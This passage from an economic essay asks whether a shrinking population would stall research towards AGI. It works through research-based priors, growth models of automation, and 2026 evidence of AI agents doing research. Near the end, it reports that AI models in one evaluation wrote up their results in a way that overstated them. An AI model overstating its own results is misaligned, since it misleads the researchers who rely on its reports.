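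The next table compares this with Laplace's rule and with two simpler assumptions. Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution to people who think they know how much research would very probably be enough to build AGI. Under this distribution, each doubling of research up to that amount is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI.

| Starting assumption | Chance of never reaching AGI if research ends at 4 times the past total | If it ends at 20 times |
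|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 25% | 5% |
| Log-uniform, limit of 10 times past research | 40% | 0% |
| Log-uniform, limit of 1,000 times past research | 80% | 57% |
| Davidson's research-based rule, central values | 93% | 87% |

All of these figures are illustrative and assume that AI research grows in step with research in general. They differ so much because they give the next doubling of research very different chances of producing AGI, such as 50 per cent under Laplace's rule and about 3.5 per cent under Davidson's. So the 25 per cent is one of many answers that someone with no relevant knowledge could defend, and it is near the low end.

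Davidson's rule also has odd consequences at such long range. It gives a 50% chance that AGI would require more than 200 million times all the AI research done by 2020, which few people would believe if asked directly. Davidson designed the rule to forecast the next few decades, and he worried more about giving the distant future too little probability than too much.

Adding some doubt about whether AGI is possible does not fix Laplace's rule either. In a reply under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson starts with a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible and assigns the other 80 per cent to Laplace's rule. Because the rule makes early success so likely, 64 years of failure would raise the chance of impossibility to 92 per cent. If the chance of success in the first year were 1 in 100 instead, the chance of impossibility would rise to only 29 per cent.

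### Why productivity is a poor guide to AI

The calculations based on Jones's model measure progress by TFP, which averages over the whole economy. Most of the ideas that raise TFP have no bearing on AGI, and those that do can advance much faster. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis in which better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. TFP growing at 1 per cent a year would have risen by 7 per cent in that time.

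Chip research shows how much this can change the ceiling. If chip density were growing by 35 per cent a year when the research workforce began to shrink by 1 per cent a year, and β were 0.2, density could still rise about 33,000-fold, though physical limits would presumably stop it first. With TFP and a β of 3, the same decline in the workforce allows a rise of only 59 per cent. If the threshold for AGI is a level of algorithms and hardware, a ceiling on TFP is very weak evidence of whether the world will reach it.

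AI research is also much younger than research as a whole. Davidson estimates from the number of published papers that it grows by about 11 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for American research since 1930. At 11 per cent, all past AI research amounts to nine or ten years of present effort. If the field began shrinking by 1 per cent a year today, it would still do about ten times as much research as it has done so far. The chance of never reaching AGI would then be about 9 per cent under Laplace's rule, instead of 25 per cent. Under Davidson's it would be 89 per cent, so the two still give very different results with a better measure of research.

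Progress towards AGI also depends on computing power. This requires money, factories and electricity, and it can grow quickly while the number of people stays the same. When Davidson counts increases in the computing power of the largest training runs as trials, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 8 to 15 per cent.

### The missing evidence about AI

Davidson deliberately excludes what AI systems have achieved, comparisons to the brain, the opinions of AI researchers and any estimate of how far the field has come. He acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds the method valuable mainly as a check on forecasts that use such evidence, since those forecasts might all share the same mistake. Davidson has moved on to other questions. He now works at the research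 organisation Forethought, where his profile, *Tom Davidson*, lists a September 2026 article on why a shortage of data won't prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

The 25 per cent figure leaves out the same evidence. It depends only on how much research people have done, how much they will do, and the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet. It would be the same whether the best AI system in the world were a chess program or could already do nine-tenths of a scientist's job.

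Bayes' theorem shows how strong the missing evidence, the observed abilities of AI, would have to be to lower the chance that the remaining research falls short of the threshold. To lower that chance from 25 to 5 per cent, those abilities would have to be about six times as likely if the research would reach the threshold as if it would not. To lower it from Davidson's 93 per cent to 5 per cent, they would have to be about 260 times as likely.

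Six times is a modest requirement. Even 260 times is less extreme than it seems, because most of the far thresholds in Davidson's rule are millions of times all past AI research. If AGI required that much research, it would be very surprising for a program to solve research problems like the one Jones gave o1 Pro. But such abilities are weaker evidence against a threshold only five or ten times past research, which a world with declining research could narrowly fail to reach.

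## How much automation of research would offset fewer researchers

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that only people do research. Jones names AI as one way the Empty Planet result could fail, since machines might help produce enough ideas for living standards to keep growing while the population falls. How much automation that would take depends on the research tasks that machines still can't do. If those tasks delay all the others, a very large share of research has to be automated to replace the missing people. If additional machines can make up for a shortage of people, growth can eventually sustain itself.

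### When every research task is essential

Weak links are essential tasks that are hard to automate, so they limit output however much everything else improves. Kremer, who also compared the isolated regions, published a model of this in 1993. He got the idea partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) includes a newer example from Jones. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. In research, according to Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

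Suppose that research consists of many equally important tasks and can go no faster than the slowest of them. Machines then take over a share m of the tasks people do today, and do them as fast as anyone could want. This would achieve nothing if everyone else stayed where they were. But the people who used to do those tasks can move to the remaining ones, so N people now concentrate on a share 1 − m of the work:

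effective research = N ÷ (1 − m)

Automating half the tasks has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. After a century of 1 per cent annual decline, 37 per cent of the population is left, so machines would have to do 63 per cent of today's research tasks to keep effective research constant. At South Korea's fertility rate of about 0.75, only 3.5 per cent of the population is left after a century, and machines would have to do about 96.5 per cent of those tasks.

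Real research is probably less rigid than this. A team with excellent simulations can get by with fewer experiments, for example. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written ε here. It is zero in the strict case, and when it reaches one, no task is essential any more. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in 2025, give a general formula for production with automated tasks. Applied to research with plenty of machines, it becomes

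effective research = N × (1 ÷ (1 − m))^(1/(1−ε))

The table gives the share of today's research tasks that machines would have to take over within a century to offset the decline in researchers.

| Yearly population decline | Strict case (ε = 0) | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 30% | 22% |
| 1% | 63% | 50% | 39% |
| 3.35% | 96.5% | 90% | 81% |

These shares are lower than some well-known weak-links results might suggest. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the American economy, output would rise by only 18 per cent with ε at 0.3. Infinitely productive software would raise output by at most about 2 per cent if ε is 0.5 or less. But these calculations hold everything else fixed, so workers whose tasks are automated don't move to other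 work. If people did all research and machines then took over a third of the tasks, effective research would rise by about 78 per cent once those people had moved to the other two-thirds.

AI could also make discovery much faster without making the economy grow much faster, if the economy still needs people for work such as looking after children and rewiring old buildings. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that AI is unlikely to make output explode, but predicts that it will still speed up science and technology.

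### What a single round of automation would achieve

Suppose machines took over some of today's research tasks immediately and none later. Effective research would be higher at every population size, but it would still shrink as fast as the population. The next table uses the strict case, with β = 3, λ = 1, the idea stock growing by 1 per cent a year just before the automation, and the population falling by 1 per cent a year.

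| Share of research tasks automated | Future research, in years of today's effort | Future ÷ past research | Ceiling on the idea stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 59% above today |
| 50% | 200 | 6 | 91% above |
| 80% | 500 | 15 | 152% above |
| 90% | 1,000 | 30 | 214% above |
| 99% | 10,000 | 300 | 570% above |

If 80 per cent of research were automated, population decline would take 161 years to bring effective research back to its earlier level, or 48 years at South Korea's eventual rate of decline. The ceiling rises slowly because ideas keep getting harder to find, but total research rises quickly.

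The effect of partial automation on the chance of never reaching AGI depends on how much more research AGI requires. Under Laplace's rule, automating 80 per cent of tasks reduces that chance from 25 to 6 per cent. Under Davidson's more sceptical assumptions, it reduces the chance only from 93 to 87 per cent. Partial automation would therefore be enough if research were otherwise going to fall slightly short of AGI, but would help little if it were going to fall short by a factor of a thousand.

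### Whether automation would keep going

Machines could also take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. Effective research in the strict case would then grow at a rate of x − η, so it would never shrink as long as automation is faster than population decline.

Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly machines took over tasks in several American industries. They used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and identify which ones machines were doing in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". In private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2 per cent.

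If machines took over research tasks at the rate for private business, 1.7 per cent a year, effective research would grow by 0.7 per cent a year despite a 1 per cent annual decline in population. With β at 3, the idea stock would eventually grow by about 0.23 per cent a year, without a ceiling. At South Korea's rate of population decline, automation at 1.7 per cent a year would be too slow to offset the loss of researchers, but 4.2 per cent would be enough.

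However, some of this automation may already be included in the estimates of β. Microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers took over research tasks throughout the period those estimates cover, and growth did not speed up. If machines added 1.7 per cent a year to effective research over that period, and the estimates left this out, ideas have been getting harder to find faster than a β of 3 implies. The true β would be about 4.7, and growth would settle at 0.15 per cent a year instead of 0.23. The stock of ideas would still grow without limit, but growth would beat the old trend only if automation went faster than it has historically.

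A more serious problem is that automation depends on new ideas, because somebody has to invent the machine that takes over the next task. If discovery slows because there are fewer people, automation should slow too, and x would not stay at 1.7 per cent for centuries. But in the loop that Le Van and his co-authors describe, knowledge raises output and output funds research, and the extra output would also pay for more machines. Whether growth lasts depends on how strong this feedback is.

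### When machines can make up for a shortage of people

Jones's equations can include the feedback if machines appear in both production and research. Let K be the stock of capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers:

Y = A^σ × K^κ × N^(1−κ)

R = K^a × N^(1−a)

As before, σ sets how much a larger idea stock raises output. The exponent κ sets how much capital contributes to production, and the exponent a does the same for research. In a competitive market, each equals capital's share of costs in that activity. The elasticity of substitution is one in this version, so enough machines can make up for any shortage of people. This version is therefore much more favourable to automation than the weak-links case.

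If capital grows in proportion to output, K can replace Y in the production equation. Solving for K gives

K ∝ A^(σ/(1−κ)) × N

and putting this into the equation for research effort gives

R ∝ A^(aσ/(1−κ)) × N

Research effort now rises with the idea stock. In the idea production function, N^λ becomes R^λ, so the growth rate of ideas, g, is

g ∝ N^λ × A^(λaσ/(1−κ) − β)

The idea stock grows at the rate g and the population shrinks at the rate η, so g itself changes at the proportional rate

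(dg/dt) ÷ g = (λaσ/(1−κ) − β) × g − λη

The term λaσ/(1−κ) is the strength of the feedback from ideas to output to machines and back to ideas. It counteracts β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The last term is the loss of people. Trammell and Korinek's review gives the condition under which the feedback outweighs β when the population is constant, but it does not include the equation for a shrinking population or the numbers derived from it here.

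If the feedback is weaker than β, growth always fades and the idea stock still has a ceiling. Partial automation raises that ceiling, because the formula is the same as before except that the smaller number β − λaσ/(1−κ) replaces β.

If the feedback is stronger than β, growth can sustain itself, but only if it starts fast enough. The minimum is

g = λη ÷ (λaσ/(1−κ) − β)

This is the same unstable balance as in the model of Le Van and his co-authors. Growth that starts faster accelerates until something outside the model, such as an energy shortage, slows it, and growth that starts slower fades.

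If σ and λ are 1, β is 3 and capital is equally important in production and research (κ = a), the feedback is a ÷ (1 − a), which reaches 3 when a is 0.75. The table shows the results for values of a around 0.75 if the idea stock initially grows by 1 per cent a year.

| Capital's exponent in production and research | Population falls 1% a year | Population falls 3.35% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Ceiling 65% above today | Ceiling 25% above |
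| 0.50 | Ceiling 73% above | Ceiling 26% above |
| 0.70 | Ceiling 115% above | Ceiling 31% above |
| 0.75 | Ceiling 172% above | Ceiling 35% above |
| 0.85 | Growth accelerates | Ceiling 82% above |
| 0.90 | Growth accelerates | Growth accelerates |

If the exponent is exactly 0.75, technology still reaches a ceiling, because the feedback offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas but not the loss of people. If growth starts at 1 per cent, the exponent has to exceed 0.80 to overcome a 1 per cent decline in population, and about 0.86 if population declines at South Korea's eventual rate. These thresholds are probably a little too high, because automation would also bring a burst of new spending on research machines, so growth would start above 1 per cent.

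Capital's share of research has normally been far below 0.75. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, report that equipment and software make up about 4 per cent of direct research spending at American universities, about 6 per cent in science and engineering, and 15 per cent in physics. They also estimated how much computing power and human skill contributed to progress in two computer-vision tasks, using 151 deep-learning models published between 2012 and 2021. They concluded that research with deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as ordinary American science and engineering. That would put capital's share between a quarter and a third, still far below the switching point.

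In their growth model, spreading this kind of research through the economy would make productivity grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years. But long-run growth in the model is a multiple of population growth, and AI only increases the multiple, so long-run growth is still zero if the population is constant. If the population shrinks, productivity eventually levels off, and AI would raise the level it reaches.

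### Automating research without automating production

The feedback can stay too weak even when machines do all the research (a = 1). If capital's exponent in production is still only a third, the feedback is 1.5, half of what a β of 3 requires. Ideas would make the economy richer, but the shortage of workers in factories and offices would limit how many machines it could build for research.

Trammell and Korinek also conclude, for a constant population, that automating research alone would not keep growth going forever at the usual estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) state in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that when machines can do all research, growth explodes if λ/β plus capital's exponent in production is greater than 1. With λ/β at about 0.32, that exponent would have to be at least 0.68, about twice its present value. Both results describe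 the very long run, though, and a world in which machines did all the research would already have AGI.

In the short run, machines like that would make the birth rate almost irrelevant to research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. This capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, it grows by about 1.6 per cent a week, which would more than offset a year of 1 per cent population decline. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough hardware to replace one worker would cost about $15,000, again assuming software as efficient as the brain. If the world's 9 to 10 million researchers declined by 1 per cent a year, the hardware to replace each year's loss would cost less than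 $1.5 billion.

These figures assume that AGI already exists, though. Until it does, adding more chips does little for the tasks that still need people.

Trammell and Korinek also make an argument that would apply earlier. If machines that can do all work can be built at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. Population decline could weaken this argument, because in Jones's model wages stop rising as the stock of ideas nears its ceiling. If incomes levelled off 59 per cent above today's, machines that paid for themselves only at double today's wages would never be worth building.

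They also give several reasons why the feedback might be stronger than the usual estimates imply. One is that the average ability of researchers has probably fallen as more people have gone into research, which makes ideas look harder to find than they are. AI developers could avoid this decline by running many copies of their best system. One estimate they cite adjusts for falling ability and raises λ/β from about a third to three-fifths, which would lower the switching point in the table from 0.75 to about 0.63. AI might also consider larger combinations of ideas than a human brain can, or work as one integrated system instead of many separate minds. In chips λ/β is about 5, and in AI software it also appears to be above 1. If such fields supplied most of what research needed, automated research could speed itself up even while goods production still relied on people.

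But research also needs information from the rest of the world. Drug trials take time, and engineers learn from products that people actually use. Trammell and Korinek point out that even many virtual Einsteins might run short of such information if the economy around them wasn't growing.

### AI that only helps human researchers

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) dismiss AGI as science fiction and model the weaker kind of AI, a tool that makes human researchers more productive. Their main model has two stocks of ideas, one for AI algorithms and one for everything else, and growth in each makes researchers in the other field more productive.

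The paper sets β to 3.1 for ordinary ideas and 0.4 for algorithms, based on estimates for the American economy and for computer chips. With λ at 0.8 and the number of researchers growing by 1 per cent a year, the stock of ordinary ideas grows by 1.6 per cent a year in the long run and the stock of algorithms by 5.2 per cent. When the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year instead, the reported growth rates are −1.6 and −5.2 per cent. These negative rates can't be literally right, because nothing in the equations destroys ideas. Growth would instead fall towards zero and both stocks would approach a ceiling, as in Jones's model. But the paper's main conclusion holds. If AI can only multiply the work of human researchers, and ideas keep getting harder to find in both fields, whether progress lasts still depends on the number of people.

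This can take a very long time to matter. Almeida and colleagues also ran the model with official projections in which American population growth falls from 0.5 per cent a year to −1 per cent by the end of the century. In the simulation, both stocks of ideas grew quickly at first and then more slowly, but at the end of the century ordinary ideas were still growing by 2.6 per cent a year and algorithms by 9 per cent.

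They find one important exception. If each new algorithm makes the next one easier to find, growth can explode even with a shrinking population. In their example, this requires a β of −0.4 for algorithms, and growth also has to start fast enough. They consider such values unlikely.

Almeida and colleagues also report a simple formula of Jones's for partly automated research, in which ideas grow at the rate

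n ÷ (β − α)

where n is population growth and α is the automated share of research tasks. As α approaches β, growth explodes. Jones's example has a β of 0.66, so automating two-thirds of research would be enough. If n is negative, the formula gives a positive growth rate only when α is greater than β, and that rate is the minimum from which growth can sustain itself, not one to which it settles. With a β of 3, α would have to be above 3, which is impossible for a share. The example is therefore much more optimistic than Jones's own calibration of the Empty Planet model.

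In some models, too much automation even slows discovery down. *Bridging Distant Ideas*, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) 

takes as its subject, means combining knowledge from fields that are far apart. In a simulation there, AI makes such combinations easier, but competition leads firms to choose ideas that are closer together. Beyond a certain share of automated tasks, further automation slows the growth of knowledge. Trammell and Korinek describe another model, in which AI speeds up one stage of research and thereby shortens the period in which firms can profit from the other, so they invest less. Both results depend on firms doing research for profit, and public funding could presumably offset some of the effect.

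### Simulations with weak links

Jones and Tonetti built the most detailed model of how automation might proceed, with weak links in both production and research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In the March 2026 version, ε is 0.3, λ is 1 and β is 3, so ideas are as hard to find as in Jones's Empty Planet calibration.

They simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than they would have been with constant growth. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060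 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones's projections have changed between versions, though growth in the slow scenario has stayed slow in all of them. In slides from February 2026, Jones projected incomes 19 per cent above the trend by 2060 in the slow scenario. In the May slides, the gain was 15 per cent, and growth in the fast scenario reached 13 per cent by 2040.

Both scenarios assume that the population grows by 1 per cent a year, which is hard to reconcile with any of the population projections. This matters a great deal in the slow one. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth is

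Φn ÷ (1 − Φ)

where n is again population growth. Φ is 0.95 in the slow scenario, so a population growing by 1 per cent a year would eventually bring growth of 19 per cent a year. A constant population would bring none.

Jones and Tonetti don't simulate a shrinking population, but their long-run equations allow a rough estimate. If the population fell by 1 per cent a year and the idea stock started out growing by 1 per cent, the stock would level off about 154 per cent above its starting point, compared with 59 per cent without automation. The result depends heavily on the measured pace of automation. If the true rate were half the Deep Research figure, Φ would be about 0.57 and the idea stock would level off about 90 per cent above its starting point.

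In the fast scenario, Φ is 2.06 and growth can explode without any population growth. If the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the idea stock must be growing by at least 0.31 per cent a year for growth to explode, and its growth rate starts at 1 per cent. At South Korea's eventual rate of decline, the minimum would be about 1.05 per cent, slightly above the starting rate, so the outcome could go either way.

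Long-run growth also depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, output no longer needs people, and population decline can't stop growth. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth in the simulations eventually slows to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. With a shrinking population, even that growth would fade, because people get better at those tasks through new ideas. The simulations can't show which outcome is more likely, because the two look almost identical for the first 75 years of the slow scenario.

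### Critics who expect faster automation

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as an account of past automation but doubts that it captures what is new about AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but companies have a strong incentive to work on whichever task is slowing down the rest. The model also treats all ideas alike, so it has no way for AI to specifically improve AI. And it assumes that λ and β stay the same, although AI might change them by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.

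Coey's point about incentives is especially relevant to a shrinking workforce. A shortage of researchers could encourage companies to automate research, just as Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that a shortage of young workers encourages automation in general. Companies might still fail, because a task that is valuable to automate can also be very hard to automate, but this incentive makes the assumption of a fixed pattern of automation look too pessimistic. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

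Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The disagreement is mainly about when machines will be able to do general-purpose work. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems that can learn many different tasks had much effect on the economy. The blog forecasts that by about 2030 AI and robots will be more productive than people at every task that growth requires. The remaining weak links would be things like energy, which a falling population would not make worse.

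The part of this forecast about robots is the least certain, but AI research needs robots less than most other work does. Writing code, running experiments on computers and analysing the results require no physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that might need people for decades include caring for a patient with dementia and running a kindergarten classroom, neither of which is a step in building AGI. Weak links could therefore hold down economic growth for a long time while slowing AI research much less. The human tasks most likely to slow AI research are choosing what to work on, judging whether a result is right, and the physical work of making chips and building power stations.

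## What AI already contributes to research

In 2026 the leading AI companies began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does. Most concern agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing its errors. The figures are the best evidence so far on whether AI can make up for a shortage of researchers, although many come from the companies that sell the agents.

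### Agents inside the AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish researchers' tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

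These percentages cover only the work researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that agents do nearly half of OpenAI's research. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which jobs agents are good at, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. But in a September report with the same main title, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more complex work over time, which would lower the success rate. It also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

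Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried to measure AI's share of all its research and development. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they take, so this figure is closer to the automated share in the weak-links formula than OpenAI's success rates are. However, Claude supplied some of the ratings.

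### Whether AI research has become faster

An experiment is a better test than a company's records. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study compares two AI models, so it can't show how much either improves on working without AI. Most research also has no score as easy to measure as a script's running time.

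METR also studied a whole company, Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. When they included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4 times.

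Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Another explanation for the acceleration is also plausible. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (LessWrong, begun 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models showed a similar doubling in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. That speed-up coincided with the introduction of reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems at length before answering. Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. If so, AI's share of the acceleration is well below 80 per cent.

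A second apparent acceleration is even harder to interpret. OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

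The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary human work could explain most of this. In this explanation, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with much more computing power. But OpenAI staff told interviewers that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both could be true, and we can't tell from the loss curve how much each contributed.

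A lower loss also doesn't necessarily make a model a better researcher. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Broader capability indices don't show the same break in trend. METR researchers tentatively suggest that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

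### How much human effort agents replace

These measurements translate roughly into extra researchers. If Claude does 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and every task is essential, the weak-links formula gives 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times as much effective research from the same staff. OpenAI asked 101 people a hypothetical question, and the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If a team with agents is equally productive with 60 per cent of its people, each person produces about 1.67 times as much.

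METR's assessment of Anthropic can also be converted into a multiplier. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress would be 1.18 times as fast without AI, so AI multiplies it by about 1.6. The table shows how long each gain would offset a falling population if the gain applied to all research and never grew.

| Evidence | Implied multiple of research effort | Years offset at 1% decline | Years offset at 3.35% decline |
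|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's work | 1.35 | 30 | 9 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 1.6 | 48 | 14 |
| OpenAI's headcount question | 1.67 | 51 | 15 |
| METR's pilot, newer model against older | 1.8 | 59 | 18 |

The table's rows measure different things, and each measure has a serious flaw. People answering a hypothetical question may overrate their tools, and a speed-up in benchmark scores could come from more computing power. Ho and Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI say the debate about how much AI researchers would accelerate progress rests on much shakier data than most people realise, and they call for more experiments. Still, even the lowest figure in the table would make up for three decades of population decline in the field that matters most for AGI, and most of that gain appeared within six months.

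Figures on how long agents run make their contribution look much larger. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 3.1 for each human workday in August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the August figure counts the work handed to agents, not the researchers they could replace. If agents add the equivalent of two-thirds of a researcher for each real one, as the headcount question suggests, 5.7 agent workdays are worth about 0.67 human workdays, so an agent workday is worth about 12 per cent of a human one.

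More code doesn't necessarily mean much more research either. Kwa, of METR, uses weak-links reasoning to argue that if other essential work takes half of researchers' time before coding speeds up, even instant coding can't more than double useful output.

Extending these gains to all of science would also be expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, which comes to about $550,000 over a 230-day working year. Giving the same amount to each of the world's 9 to 10 million researchers would cost at least $5 trillion a year, more than 4 per cent of world output. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, but agents used this heavily are not yet a cheap substitute for researchers everywhere.

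### Discoveries in mathematics and cryptography

Besides saving time on routine work, AI has made mathematical discoveries that had eluded people for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the models completed the proof on 18 October and that a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, followed the next day.

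In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This conjecture, open since the late 1970s, is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. Under the conjecture, the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, also appeared that month and was made with AI. OpenAI has also announced advances on open problems in geometry and cryptography.

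The attack on HAWK shows most clearly how much human effort AI-assisted research takes. HAWK was a candidate American standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength. The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

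These results weaken the assumption that the number of new ideas depends on the number of people. Even if twice as many mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades, they might still not have solved them by 2026. The theorems matter here because people might have expected finding an original argument to be one of the last tasks that only humans could do. None of them is itself a step towards AGI, and their effect on TFP will probably be negligible for years.

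Checking the results also takes work. On 6 October OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts, many with formal versions of their proofs. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The proof checker Lean can do much of the checking in mathematics, where the problem is stated in advance and a correct solution stays correct, but in most of science someone has to decide what to measure, run an experiment and judge whether the result means anything.

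### The work that remains with people

Two studies in 2026 tested AI on this less tidy kind of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which models tried to invent a machine-learning method as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. According to Owen's full report, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though they did not fully solve the task and had already been exposed to the human method.

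In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running AI models, further credits for experiments and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering without help, but when the original authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, they gave them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

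The agents had proposed directions close to the ones the human researchers took, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and both agents used less than half of their budget for AI models. They had AI reviewers criticise dozens of drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. A second model with different software made nearly all the same mistakes.

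Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and could have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge all of this but say that the papers were unambiguously poor. More recent models may do better, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for employees.

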